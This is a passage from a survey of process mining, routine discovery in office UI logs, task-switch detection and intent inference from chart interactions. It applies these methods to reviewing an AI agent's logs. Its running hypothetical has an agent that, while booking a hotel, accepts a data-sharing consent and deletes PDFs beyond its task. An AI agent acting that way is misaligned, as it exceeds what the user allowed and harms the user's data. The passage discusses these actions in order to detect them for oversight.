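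Rules are harder to apply when one kind of event fits several activities. Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning for Efficiently Analyzing Low-Level Process Event Streams*, illustrate this with a hospital log of six events:

1. Contact the patient
2. Gather clinical data
3. Take a blood sample
4. Measure blood pressure
5. Measure temperature
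6. Insert a cannula

In a hospital example, the activities are preparation, hospitalization and pre-surgery, and taking blood could belong to any of them. One reading assigns events 1–2 to preparation, 3–5 to hospitalization and 6 to pre-surgery. Another assigns events 1–2 to preparation, 3–4 to hospitalization and 5–6 to pre-surgery. If the hospital requires pre-surgery to begin within three events of the end of preparation, only the second reading is valid, because preparation ends at event 2 and pre-surgery must begin by event 5.

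The method checks many readings at once using abstract argumentation, a formal way to work out which claims can be accepted together. Each claim is a node in a graph, for example "event 3 is the first event of the first hospitalization". An arrow from one claim to another means that the first attacks the second, and extra nodes represent broken rules. A set of claims is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every outside claim that attacks one of them. The largest acceptable sets correspond exactly to the valid readings of the log. To explain why a reading was rejected, the program can list the rules it breaks.

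Loose rules leave too many possible interpretations of the events. A small neural network, trained on labelled cases, therefore estimates how likely each activity is for the current event. The argumentation program sets the probability of any invalid activity to zero and rescales the others. If the network gave three activities 60%, 30% and 10% and the rules excluded the first, the user would see 75% and 25% for the other two.

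In tests on 30,000 synthetic cases with 16 activities, the combination was more accurate than either part alone, by about 20% over the network in one configuration. The combination also held up better with less training data. However, the cases came from the same rules that the program used, so the rules were always correct. Real employees break rules, and experts misremember them. If every reading of a log breaks the rules, the program finds no valid one. This could be a helpful warning for a user checking an agent, provided the rules are good enough that it rarely happens.

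### Who names the activities

In supervised methods, people supply the labels, either in the training cases or in the rules. Unsupervised methods find groups of events that occur together but don't identify what each group is for. Mannhardt and Tax leave it to someone who knows the business to name their patterns. Tax and Sidorova write that the usual alternative is to join the names of the events in the group, and that the results soon become unreadable. For example, the name of one cluster in the building-permit log combines four activities, starting with forwarding the application to the competent authority.

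Language models can now take over some of this work. In *IoT Miner*, Brzychczy, Jessen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to name six clusters of readings from a loading machine in an underground mine. The readings covered five engine signals, such as speed and fuel rate. GPT-4 received summary statistics for each cluster and one of three prompts. The shortest prompt contained only a request for labels, a longer one gave examples of activities, and the longest also described the machine's work cycle and how to interpret the signals. In this study, more detailed prompts led to more accurate and more consistent labels.

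This saves an analyst some useful work, but the benefit is limited. The longest prompt described how the machine loads rock, hauls it, dumps it and returns, so it already contained most of the possible answers. The result shows that a language model can match clusters to activities that people have described, which is easier than naming an activity nobody expected. Language models that label an agent's actions usually have text and screenshots to work with, but they must also infer what the agent intends, which is harder.

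### Where agent logs differ

Process mining depends on knowing which events belong to the same case. Van Zelst and colleagues reviewed only techniques that assume a process with many recorded instances, because otherwise a pattern could combine events from different cases. A claims system, for example, puts the claim number on every event, which identifies the case. Recordings of office work usually have no such identifier, and an agent's log may not either. Treating each agent session as a case works if the session contains one task, but not if the agent switches tasks, such as by fetching a rail invoice halfway through booking a hotel.

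Most of these methods also need events that come in a fixed set of types. "Register request" is the same text every time, so a program can count it. An agent, however, may click on coordinates or write a new shell command for each job. If the program treats each distinct click or command as its own type, almost every such event is unique and no pattern repeats. If it uses broad types instead, moving one PDF and deleting all of them could both be recorded as "run shell command", and later steps couldn't distinguish them.

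The need for repeated examples is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Local process model mining ranks patterns by frequency, clustering needs many sessions, and sequence labelling needs many labelled cases. But a user who wants to know what the agent did this morning has only one log. Patterns from other people's bookings might help, but an agent that writes a program to do the job may produce few of the same events.

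Some agents come close to meeting all three conditions. An agent that handles thousands of refund requests through a fixed set of API calls, with a request number on each call, produces much the same kind of log as a claims department. Even with such a log, discovery would tend to treat a single stray deletion as noise and leave it out of the model. Conformance checking suits the reviewer better. It would flag the deletion because a model of normal refunds doesn't allow it, as long as the abstraction step had kept the event in the log.

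## How are repeated routines found in recordings of office work?

Much office work consists of short routines that people repeat, such as copying customer details from a spreadsheet into a web form. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that replays these routines by clicking and typing in the same applications people use. A company first has to find out which routines its employees repeat. Interviews and observation can reveal the obvious ones, but in a large organisation the rest are scattered across many processes, so researchers have tried to find them in recordings of people's work.

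### What the recordings contain

These recordings are called user interaction logs, or UI logs. Abb and Rehse reviewed 27 publications and ten commercial tools in *Process-related user interaction logs* (2024) and found six attributes that most of the logs share. Here they are for one event in which someone fills in a form.

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Edit |
| Element acted on | Name field |
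| Position in the interface | New Customer form |
| Application | Web browser |
| Input value | Ana Silva |
| Timestamp | 10:02:26 |

The logs differ a good deal in how much one event covers. Some distinguish left, right and middle mouse clicks, while Microsoft's recorder can record both a single click and "launch web browser" as events in the same log.

Logs of office work usually have no case identifier, so a morning's log may cover forty customers with nothing to show where one ends and the next begins. In the commercial tools, people label tasks by hand. Splitting the log at pauses is an alternative, but someone working through a list may not pause between customers.

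### Finding where a routine starts and ends

In *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020) look for loops in the log. When somebody finishes one form and starts another, an earlier event appears again in the log, which marks the boundary between them.

Suppose an employee copies three customers' names and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a form and clicks the Help button by mistake while entering the second customer's details. The log has 19 events, numbered here in the order they happened.

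| Event | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click New Record | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Copy from column A | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Paste into Name | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Click Help | – | 10 | – |
| Copy from column B | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| Paste into Phone | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Click Submit | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The table already simplifies the raw log, in which no two copy events are the same. For example, event 2 copies "Ana Silva" from cell A2, and event 8 copies "Tom Reed" from cell A3. The program first normalises the events by keeping details of where each action took place, such as the application, button or column, and dropping the data. Here it also drops the row number, so events 2, 8 and 15 all become "copy from column A". An expert chooses which details to keep. If the row number were kept, these events would count as three different actions, and the final routine would contain no copying.

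Next, the program builds a graph with one node for each distinct event and an arrow from x to y wherever y directly follows x in the log. The 19 events give seven nodes and eight arrows. Seven arrows lead forward through the form, including the detour through Help, and the eighth leads from Submit back to New Record.

Real graphs can have many overlapping loops, which makes arrows like that last one harder to spot than in this example. The program looks for a set of nodes that can all reach one another. It then looks for the node in that set that every path from the start of the log must pass through before reaching the others. An arrow that leads back to this node from inside the set is called a back-edge. The program records the back-edges, removes them, and searches for smaller loops in what remains. In the example, the only back-edge runs from Submit to New Record.

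A segment is one run of the routine. It starts at the event a back-edge points to and ends at the event the back-edge comes from, so the program finds segments at events 1–6, 7–13 and 14–19. The misclick stays in the second segment. If the employee had clicked Help between two forms, the program would have discarded the click as noise because it fell between segments. Clicking Submit too early would have caused a bigger error, because the program would have ended the segment halfway through the form.

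### Choosing among frequent patterns

Once the log is cut into segments, the program can search for patterns that occur in many of them. Cutting the log first makes this search practical because algorithms that search one long sequence scale up only when patterns must match exactly, and algorithms that tolerate extra events need a collection of sequences.

A pattern's support is the share of segments that contain its events in order, with gaps allowed. In the example, the six intended actions have a support of 3/3, and the version with the click on Help has a support of 1/3. Fragments such as "copy from column A, paste into Name" also have a support of 3/3, but the algorithm drops any pattern that is part of a longer one with the same support.

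Leno and colleagues compare four ways to rank the remaining patterns. Frequency is the number of segments that contain the pattern, length is its number of events, and coverage is the share of the log that its occurrences account for. The fourth measure, cohesion, rewards long patterns with few interruptions:

cohesion = length − median number of extra events inside an occurrence

| Pattern | Frequency | Length | Coverage | Cohesion |
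|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six intended actions | 3 | 6 | 18/19 | 6 |
| Same actions plus Help | 1 | 7 | 7/19 | 7 |

The version with the mistake ranks higher on both length and cohesion. A minimum support of 0.5 would exclude it, but the 0.1 that Leno and colleagues used in their tests would not. In a log with 100 repetitions, 0.1 would exclude a mistake that someone made once. After choosing the best pattern, the program removes every occurrence of it and searches again, so each event belongs to at most one routine.

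Dev and Liu introduced cohesion in *Identifying Frequent User Tasks from Application Logs* (2017), using logs from a photo editor. They ignored the order of operations because users might, for example, check an image's size before or after cropping it. In 10,000 sequences of events, they found 738 groups of operations that each occurred in at least 10% of the sequences, too many for an analyst to read through. They ranked the 540 groups with three or more operations and asked ten experienced users to rate 36 of them from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to be a frequent task.

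The 16 groups with the highest cohesion all got average ratings above 3, and 14 of them got 4.3 or more. Only nine of the top 16 groups from an earlier method, which favours operations that occur within a short stretch of the log, were rated above 3. That method penalises repetition, even though someone who crops an image five times before checking its size is still doing one task. Cohesion counts only operations that don't belong to the task.

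The participants looked at highlighted examples of each group before rating it, so the study shows that people could make sense of the groups but not whether they would have chosen the same ones. They didn't think every frequent group had a purpose. They described one group, which combined transforming, moving and deleting a layer, as an attempt to fix a mistake, and another as pointless. Two other groups accomplished the same task with different operations, which a program that only matches event names can't detect.

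### How well the method finds routines

Leno and colleagues tested their method on 13 logs. Nine were synthetic, with 100 to 2,000 runs each. One of the researchers recorded two more by entering 50 student records and 50 reimbursement requests, following strict guidelines. The last two came from university employees who processed scholarship applications as they normally would. The researchers also combined the student and reimbursement logs, one after the other or alternating between them.

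In the table, edit distance reflects how many edits would turn each segment into the closest true one, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Similarity compares the discovered routines with the intended ones, ignoring order, and 1 is perfect. The similarity figures are for ranking by cohesion.

| Log | True segments | Segments found | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic logs | 100–2,000 | All | 0 | 0.91–1.00 |
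| Student records | 50 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Reimbursements | 50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Student records, then reimbursements | 100 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Alternating, student records first | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Ranking patterns by frequency gave much worse results than ranking them by cohesion, because short fragments occur more often than whole routines. On the student records, the patterns ranked by frequency averaged 10 events, compared with 28 for cohesion, and similarity fell to 0.36.

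The alternating log is a mild form of interleaving, since every switch came between two complete forms. The program still merged each student record with a reimbursement, because when one task always follows another, the log loops back only after both, and the two look like a single routine.

The scholarship logs recorded two employees' ordinary work and had no reference grouping, so Leno and colleagues showed the results to the employees. The program found five versions of the work in the first log, and the employee confirmed that they were correct. It found no correct routines in the second log, even though the task was the same. That employee had several worksheets open and often switched between them just to look something up, which filled the graph with misleading loops.

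### From a routine to a robot

A frequent routine may still be impossible to automate. If an employee fills in the same form 100 times with details that customers give over the phone, the steps are the same each time, but a robot has no source for the text it must type. In *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs*, Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2021) therefore check whether software could repeat each event. Clicking, copying and pasting always pass. Editing a field passes only if the software can work out the new value from earlier data in the same run.

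The method learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. One tool searches for text operations that make the change, such as turning 11/04/1986 into 11-04-1986. If that fails, a second tool looks for values that always occur together. In the paper's example of nine student records, the status is "domestic" whenever the country is Australia and "international" for the other four countries, so a robot could fill in the status from the country. The resulting rule lists only those five countries, so a person would presumably have to fill in the status for a student from anywhere else.

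The program also merges different versions of a routine. For example, one employee may copy the name first, while another starts with the phone number. The program treats two versions as equivalent if they contain the same events, transform the data in the same way and click the same buttons in the same order. It keeps the shortest version and writes a specification that an RPA tool can turn into a robot.

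On the 11 logs with known routines, the program separated automatable events from the rest with an average F1 between 0.84 and 1. In some synthetic logs, it marked edits as automatable because it could calculate the value to enter, but the location was random, so a robot couldn't have determined where to type. It again found no correct routine in the second scholarship log.

To clean the recording, the program removes copies that the person never pasted and edits that a later edit overwrites. In one example from the paper, an employee sets a student's status to "domestic" and then corrects it to "international". A robot needs only the second edit, but someone checking an agent's work might also want to know about the first.

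### Recognising several kinds of task

A typical working day mixes several kinds of task in no fixed order, which makes loops less reliable. *Recognizing task-level events from user interaction data* (Rebmann and van der Aa, 2024) describes one remedy, in which Agostinelli and colleagues give the program a model of every task and align the log with those models. An alignment can skip events that don't fit, as in the checkout example, so in principle it could separate two routines whose events are mixed together, at least when no event fits both. But someone must first model each routine, and a company that already had those models would have less need to search its logs. Leno and colleagues also object that such models aren't available in practice.

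Rebmann and van der Aa's program doesn't need task models because it uses the words and data in the events as well as the order of the events. It can process events as they arrive. In their example, an employee deals with two emails about orders, and the program first cuts the log into four chunks.

| Events | What the employee does | Last click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Opens an email about an order and logs in | ok |
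| 5–8 | Creates order O007501 | Save order |
| 9–13 | Opens a change request and sets the quantity in order O008102 to 4 | Save order |
| 14–16 | Changes the quantity in the same order to 5 | Save order |

It makes the cuts at words that usually complete a piece of work, from a list of 20 that includes "ok", "submit", "send" and "save". A chunk may be only part of a task, so the program joins it to the next one if any of these conditions holds:

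- The kinds of event in the two chunks have often occurred together. The program averages the co-occurrence counts of the events in each chunk and treats the chunks as related if the cosine similarity of the two averages is at least 0.3.
- The last two events of one chunk share a data value, such as an order number, with the first two of the next.
- The first chunk ends in overhead, such as logging in or opening an application.
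- The same behaviour has always followed this kind of chunk, and the chunk has occurred at least three times.

The program groups the first two chunks into one task because logging in is overhead, and the last two into another because they concern the same order. Nothing links the second chunk to the third, so the program puts a boundary between them, after event 8. It could not rely on the word "save" alone to mark the end of a task, because the employee also clicks "save" in the middle of the second task.

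The program sorts tasks into types by counting how often each kind of event occurs in each task and clustering tasks with similar counts. It labels each cluster with words that are common in it and rare in the others, such as "create order". Because the label describes the whole cluster, it can miss what is unusual about one task. If an agent booked a hotel every week and one week also emptied the Downloads folder during the task, that booking would probably get the same label as the others.

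The program also replaces some of the missing case information. It uses nouns from button and field names, and identifiers from the values, to determine that an event concerns, say, order O007501. Tasks involving the same order can then be connected even if they happened days apart. In the two test logs that contained this information, the F1 scores for finding such objects were 0.90 and 0.94.

No public log contained several kinds of task with known boundaries, so Rebmann and van der Aa made three such logs by joining runs from single-task logs in random order. They also ran the 2020 loop method on the same logs.

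| Test log | True tasks | Found, words and data | Edit distance | Found, loops | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of data entry | 200 | 202 | 0.04 | 50 | 0.35 |
| The same plus travel requests | 240 | 241 | 0.05 | 101 | 0.26 |
| Creating objects in business software | 120 | 132 | 0.17 | 90 | 0.48 |

The program also sorted the tasks into types well. Its Rand index was at least 0.97 on all three logs when events arrived one at a time and it had 250 events to warm up. The Rand index is the share of task pairs that the program correctly put together or kept apart. Unlike the adjusted version, it does not correct for chance.

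The loop method did better on logs that repeated a single task, where it can be very precise. It found every task perfectly on three of the eight original logs, which the newer method didn't, but it did worse on the other five. Loops aren't enough on their own when any task could come next.

Much of that help came from simple word lists. When the researchers removed the check for overhead, the number of tasks found in the first test log rose from 202 to 302, and the edit distance rose from 0.04 to 0.35. An application with unfamiliar button names, or in another language, would need new lists. Shared data values made no difference on the first log but did on the third.

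The method also assumes that people finish one task before starting another, and the test logs were built to fit this assumption. Rebmann and van der Aa noted in 2024 that every unsupervised method for recognising tasks in UI logs had the same limitation. The language-model system by Jiang and colleagues, which separated tasks in shuffled recordings, doesn't require a task's events to be adjacent.

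### When nothing repeats

The loop method depends on repetition, and the hotel booking contains little of it. The agent repeats only one action, opening a search result, in events 6 and 8. If normalising drops the number of the result, the graph contains one loop, from opening a result to going back and opening a result again. The program starts a segment at event 6 and ends it at event 7. It starts another at event 8, but the agent never goes back again, so this segment has no end and the program discards it. Events 1 to 5 come before any segment, so they count as noise.

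Only "open a search result, go back" remains of the booking, without the data-sharing consent, the payment or the deletion. If normalising keeps the number of the search result, there is no loop, so the program finds nothing.

The method that uses words and data would probably work better, since a button marked "submit" suggests an ending even the first time it appears. But two of its four checks rely on counts from earlier events, and its labels come from comparing clusters of tasks, so a single short log provides little data for either.

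An agent can also avoid repetition that would appear in a person's log. Given the three customers in the spreadsheet, it might write a short script that fills in all the forms, and its log could then have one event where the employee's had 19. A program would have to analyse the script's code to find the repetition.

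## How do programs detect that a user has switched tasks?

Programs detect a task switch from changes in the timing of a user's events, in the text on the screen, or in the windows and applications in use. They try to identify which task the user is working on, not to divide a task into steps. For example, the user switches tasks when they leave the hotel booking to fetch the rail invoice and again when they return, but not when they move from "search" to "compare", which are steps in the same task.

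It is harder to detect that a user has returned to an earlier task than that she has left one. A program may detect the change without recognising the work as something she began earlier.

### How often people switch

In *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004), González and Mark shadowed 14 analysts, developers and managers at an investment management company for about 26 hours each, timing everything they did to the second. Outside formal meetings and personal time, people spent about three minutes on one thing, such as a phone call or a spreadsheet, before switching. Many of these switches happened within a single piece of work, so the researchers also grouped the activities into larger units, such as projects, which they called "working spheres". People worked in about ten spheres a day and stayed in one for eleven and a half minutes at a time.

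Diaries give a much lower rate. For *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions* (2004), Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite asked people in a range of jobs to write down every task switch for a week. The ten whose diaries they analysed recorded an average of 50 switches, or about ten per working day. Participants decided what counted as a task. A stockbroker listed each client call separately, while someone else wrote "Matlab coding" for a whole stretch of programming. So much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what people think is worth writing down.

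Tasks that people returned to after an interruption lasted 120 minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for other tasks, and involved more documents. A detector that loses track of interrupted work will therefore do worst on the larger projects, which users most need help keeping together.

Some switches barely appear in a computer log, where a phone call may look the same as a coffee break. The people González and Mark observed used a PC for only 37% of the day, and phone calls prompted 14% of the switches in the diaries.

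### Session timeouts

The simplest detector is a timeout, which de Leoni and Dundar used to split logs into sessions at long pauses. Analysts of web searches have usually set the timeout at 30 minutes. *Beyond the Session Timeout* (Jones and Klinkner, 2008) traces this convention to a 1994 study of web browsing that arrived at 25.5 minutes.

Suppose someone searches for a hotel, then for printer toner, and goes to lunch before finding the toner. The last column of the table shows what fraction of the distinct words in each search and the previous one appear in both.

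| Time | Search | Gap | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | refundable hotel leeds | – | – |
| 11:46 | leeds hotel parking | 6 min | 2/4 |
| 11:47 | hp 305 toner | 1 min | 0/6 |
| 11:52 | hp 305 toner next day | 5 min | 3/5 |
| 12:52 | cheap hp 305 toner | 60 min | 3/6 |

A 30-minute timeout splits the searches only at lunch, so it groups the hotel searches with the first two toner searches and puts the last toner search in a separate session. No other timeout works either, because the user switched tasks during the shortest gap, and a timeout short enough to detect that switch would separate all five searches. Splitting wherever two consecutive searches have no words in common correctly separates the hotel searches from the toner searches.

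Jones and Klinkner tested timeouts on real searches. They took three days of queries from each of 312 Yahoo! users, 8,226 queries in all. Annotators used the queries, results pages and clicks to work out what each person was trying to do. They assigned every query to a goal, meaning a single information need, and every goal to a mission, meaning a set of related needs. For example, one person's mission was to find places to hike around San Francisco, and one goal within it was to find the way to a particular trail.

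The table gives the share of gaps between consecutive queries that each threshold classified correctly as a boundary or not.

| Threshold | Goals | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| Never place a boundary | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 minutes | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| 30 minutes | 66.5% | 78.6% |
| 60 minutes | 64.2% | 77.6% |
| 120 minutes | 62.0% | 76.1% |

These figures overstate how well the timeouts work. About a quarter of the queries repeated the one before, for example because the user had refreshed the page or asked for more results, and such repeats are easy to classify. Without them, a program that placed a boundary at every gap would be right about goals 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the 30-minute timeout.

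Both errors in the toner example also occur in the data. Users paused for at least 30 minutes during 15% of goals, so the standard timeout would have split them. The hiker, however, moved from one trail to a different park within three seconds.

Thresholds can adapt to the user. *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* describes a method that finds each person's own bursts of activity instead of applying one timeout to everybody. On AOL search logs, it identified session boundaries with 98% accuracy compared with human judgments. This result is compatible with the poor results for timeouts if "session" means a period of activity, which can include several tasks. The method doesn't need the content of the queries, so users can keep that private, but it has no obvious way to separate two tasks in the same burst.

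### Comparing the text

In Jones and Klinkner's data, words were much better evidence of a task switch than pauses. A program that measured how many characters must change to turn one query into the next classified 89.0% of goal boundaries correctly, with repeated queries included. Adding the time between queries did not change its accuracy on goal boundaries.

Two queries can belong to the same goal without sharing any words, as "New York hairdresser" and "Tribeca salon" could. The researchers therefore also compared the terms in each query's search results, and used a separate log to find queries that follow one another more often than chance would explain. A classifier that combined these signals with word overlap and time reached 93.0% on goal boundaries and 90.8% on mission boundaries.

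Users had revisited or interleaved 16% of goals and 17% of missions. To reconnect the pieces, Jones and Klinkner also trained a classifier to decide whether any two queries from the same user, however far apart, belonged to the same goal or mission. It was right for 97.2% of pairs on goals and 88.8% on missions. Always answering "different goals" would score 90.9%, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The classifier's decisions can also contradict one another, by linking the first query to the second and the second to the third but not the first to the third, so a program still has to turn them into groups.

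SWISH, which Oliver and colleagues built in 2006, applies the same idea to desktop windows, grouping them by the words in their titles and by how the user switches between them. Someone who keeps moving between a spreadsheet and an email is probably using both for the same task, even if their titles have nothing in common. *Hierarchical Task Instance Mining in Interaction Histories* (Schmidt, Kastl and colleagues, 2011) reports that SWISH achieved an F1 of 0.58 on about four hours of one user's work, which contained five tasks. SWISH had to be given the number of tasks in advance.

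Schmidt and colleagues' own method uses all the text a person sees, not just the titles. It first collects everything the person did with one document or web page in one application, even if this happened in several visits. It then scores how closely two of these collections are related:

relatedness(a, b) = text similarity(a, b) × closeness in time(a, b)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the best-performing version, text similarity gives more weight to words that are frequent in one collection and rare elsewhere, and to words that stayed on the screen longer. The program repeatedly merges the two most closely related groups until no pair reaches a set threshold. It can then join a small group to another one if the user often switched between them, regardless of their text.

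Eight people at a software company tested the method. Each did five tasks, such as planning a trip or setting up a meeting, and the researchers interrupted them at random to force switches. The average F1 was 0.79, with individual results ranging from 0.53 to 0.91. This F1 measures whether the program put the right items in the right group, so it isn't comparable with the boundary scores above. The person with the lowest score had used far more web pages and documents than the person with the highest, and ordinary work is probably closer to the lowest-scoring person's session.

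Results on less controlled work support that suspicion. Schmidt and colleagues cite an earlier method by Brdiczka and Begole that grouped events by patterns of document use. On recordings of ten people that covered up to three working days, its F1 was 0.32, rising to 0.74 when the test included only the six most frequent tasks. The data and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but infrequent tasks clearly lowered that method's score substantially.

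### When one errand has several topics

Comparing text groups actions by topic, but a single task can cover more than one topic. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of someone who looks up flights and then converts the fare into another currency. A person sees the connection immediately, but the two websites share few words. *Behavior Driven Topic Transition for Search Task Identification* makes a similar point about planning a trip by web search. Each part of the plan may be a different topic, so a program that groups by topic will split the trip into several tasks. To avoid this, the paper's method learns which topics tend to follow one another.

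Pages that a user opens and rejects are also hard to group. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, some of the pages that the lowest-scoring participant had looked at and abandoned weren't placed in any of the right tasks. The researchers consider this partly an advantage, because those pages contributed nothing to the result. That is reasonable when the purpose is to help people find their documents again, but for someone checking an agent's work, the omitted pages may be the most interesting part. For example, the data-sharing pop-up in event 10 of the booking probably has little text in common with hotel pages, so a program of this kind might well leave it out.

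### Learning from labelled work

Another approach is to train a program on users' own reports of what they are doing. In TaskTracer, a research system from 2005, users associate their activity with named tasks so they can later find the records and restore the files they were using. Shen, Dietterich, Herlocker and colleagues then developed TaskPredictor, which learns from these associations and predicts the current task. Users have to notice and correct any wrong predictions.

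Koldijk (2011), in *Look what you’ve done!*, tested how far a program could get with fixed categories. Eleven office workers at a Dutch research organisation ran logging software for two weeks while they did their normal work. The program divided the day into five-minute frames and assigned each to one of twelve tasks, such as writing a report, reading email, programming, planning or searching for information. Every frame became a list of about twenty features, including:

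- the numbers of clicks, scrolls, typed characters and backspaces
- the main application, and the share of time spent in Word, Outlook, Excel and others
- the number of switches between applications
- the time of day

After excluding two people who had checked too few labels, Koldijk compared four standard classifiers: one that finds the most similar earlier frames, one that learns a tree of rules, one that combines the probabilities of individual features, and a small neural network. All four averaged slightly above 60%, but results for individual users ranged from about 40% to 80%, and each classifier did best for at least one user. *Real-time task recognition based on knowledge workers' computer activities* (2012), a later conference paper, also reports that no single classifier suited every user.

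The classifiers learned quickly, generally reaching 80% of their eventual accuracy after two and a half hours of labelled work, but what they learned was specific to each user.

| Training data | Accuracy on a given user |
|---|---|
| The same user's frames | About 40–80% |
| One other user's frames | 30% at most, about 20% on average |
| Frames from all the other users | 20–30% on average |

One reason is that people had different mixes of tasks. They also worked differently on the same task. One participant typed unusually large amounts of text when writing reports and very little when searching for information. The time spent in particular applications was a useful clue for everyone, but typing and clicking helped only when the program was trained on one person at a time.

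The accuracy for familiar users may be somewhat overstated. Users checked labels that a classifier had proposed, which could have nudged them towards agreeing with it. The tests also mixed frames from the whole recording period, so a program could be trained and tested on different parts of the same afternoon.

Many of the errors occurred because the classifier labels shorter periods than users do. A programmer who looks something up online still thinks of the whole period as programming, but the classifier labels each five-minute frame by what she is doing in it, and may label that one as searching. Koldijk suggests a second classifier that would infer the main task from the sequence of frames.

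Her categories also describe kinds of work rather than particular tasks. If someone stops writing one client's report and starts another's, both frames get the label "write report", so the labels don't show the switch. This is a serious limitation for the people she wanted to help, because the 47 employees she surveyed were involved in an average of 5.3 projects at a time and said it would be useful to have their activities linked to projects.

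### Detecting a break without recognising the task

Some applications don't need to know what the task is. Iqbal and Bailey wanted software to hold back notifications until a good moment to interrupt the user, so they used the breaks their observers had marked to train statistical models that detect breaks from features of the interaction. A model like this can work for tasks that weren't in its training data, which the classifiers above can't do. But a detected break could mean that the user is starting something new, returning to something old, or only moving on to the next paragraph.

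### Which signals work for agents

Pauses are likely to be even less useful for detecting task switches by agents than by people. An agent doesn't take breaks, and it can pay for a hotel and start on the rail invoice a second later. A long gap in its log may mean that the language model was generating a long answer, a website was slow, or the agent was waiting for the user's approval in the middle of a task.

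Typing and clicking rates also lose most of their meaning, since an agent can enter a whole file in one action. A classifier trained on office workers would probably work poorly on agents, since Koldijk's classifiers transferred poorly from one person to another. Runs of the same agent may resemble each other more than different people do, which would make training easier, but a new version of the agent could suddenly behave differently.

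Switching between windows can mislead a program when an agent works on several tasks in parallel. When a person switches frequently between two windows, this suggests that the windows belong to the same task. But if an agent books the hotel and fetches the rail invoice at the same time, events from the two tasks may alternate throughout the log, and the program could merge them by mistake. Weighting by closeness in time would make this mistake more likely. An agent that works through API calls may have no windows to compare.

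The text of the events is more dependable, because file names, web addresses, booking numbers and the contents of commands show what an action is about no matter how quickly the agent works. A language model may also connect a currency converter with a flight search, which simple word matching can't do. Jiang and colleagues' system separated shuffled tasks well.

If the agent's software also stores an identifier for each parallel run with every event, a program can separate the runs without inferring anything. The identifier doesn't separate two tasks within one run or show that an action served the user's request. The deletion in event 14 would have the same identifier as the booking, and because it involves PDFs, its text would also match the filing step.

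## How is an analyst's intent inferred from interactions with charts?

Visual analytics is the practice of exploring data through interactive charts and maps. An analyst looking for fraud might plot bank transfers by date, zoom in on one month, filter by country and click on a few accounts for details. Interaction provenance is the history of the operations that led to a finding. Researchers use it to infer the analyst's intent, meaning the question she was trying to answer at each point.

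Gotz and Zhou (2009), in *Characterizing users' visual analytic activity for insight provenance*, give the example of a financial analyst who saves only the few charts that support his recommendation, so his client can't check how he reached it. Writing down a reason for every query and filter would take him too long, while a log of clicks and drags would record every operation but not its purpose. Gotz and Zhou wanted software that could keep a meaningful record without adding to the analyst's work.

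### Why exploration is harder to segment than office work

An employee who enters student records repeats one routine, and a click on Submit usually ends each run. Exploration rarely has such a clear ending. Gotz and Zhou gave 30 people an hour with commercial tools, either to find investment opportunities in the stock market or to plan a business event in several cities. One participant looking for the best-performing companies in a sector zoomed in on technology and took notes on the strongest industries. The participant then zoomed in on software, took more notes, narrowed the view to the past 26 weeks, took notes again, changed the time range several more times, zoomed out and moved on to internet companies.

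It is hard to say whether changing the time range was still part of studying software or the start of a new question, such as whether the rankings held up over time. The participant may not have planned the change. Some people in the study worked from a definite plan, while others broke the task into parts as they went. *A Graphical Workflow Exploration Environment For Visual Analytics* (2022) describes exploration as rounds of forming and testing hypotheses, in which the findings of one round lead to the next. A segment's goal may therefore not exist until the previous segment has ended, in which case nobody could have listed it as a subgoal beforehand.

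Repetition is also less helpful. The sequence "zoom in, take notes" keeps recurring in this participant's session, but each repetition concerns a different industry or period, and the analyst cares about those differences. A program that looks for loops might still treat the sequence as a routine.

### Four levels of activity

Gotz and Zhou divide an analyst's work into four levels. They call a small operation with its own meaning, such as sorting, an "action", and the clicks and keystrokes that carry it out "events". Their running example is Bob, an analyst who must recommend investments in finance and technology.

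| Level | Bob's work | How software can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find market insights to support investment recommendations | Must infer it, unless Bob states it |
| Sub-task | Find the best and worst financial companies of the last eight weeks | Must infer it |
| Action | Sort companies by change in stock price | Can record it if the tool reports actions, and must otherwise infer it from events |
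| Event | Right-click to open a menu | Can record it directly |

Sorting the companies takes Bob about nine events, including a drag, a right-click, a menu choice and several keystrokes. Quite different events can also produce the same action. In Google Maps, for example, people can zoom in by double-clicking, dragging a slider or pressing a plus button. Event 5 of the hotel booking, "sort by price", is already an action, so that log omits the lowest-level events.

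The action level is useful because the same actions occur in many fields. Both the investors and the event planners zoomed and took notes, although their tasks had nothing in common. From several existing tools and the recordings of the 30 participants, Gotz and Zhou compiled a list of 20 action types. Each action has three parts:

Action = ⟨Type, Intent, Parameters⟩

For a sort, the type is "sort", the intent is "visual change", and the parameters are the column and the order. Roughly, an action is something a user might want to undo, so a single click in a menu is too small to count as one.

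There are only four kinds of "intent" here: changing the data, the display, the notes or the history. A program can record that Bob sorted the companies to change the display, but that record doesn't show whether he was looking for bargains or checking for an error in the prices. The program has to work out that reason, which belongs to the sub-task.

### A grammar for findings

To get from actions to sub-tasks, Gotz and Zhou rely on a habit they saw in their participants. People explored for a while, found something interesting, and then wrote a note or saved a picture of the chart. The note or picture can therefore mark the end of a segment, which they call a trail. A simple grammar describes it:

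trail → (exploration action | meta action | trail)… insight action

The vertical bars mean "or", and the dots mean the items in brackets can repeat. Exploration actions include querying, filtering and zooming. Meta actions, such as undoing or returning to an earlier view, change the history. Insight actions include writing notes and saving bookmarks.

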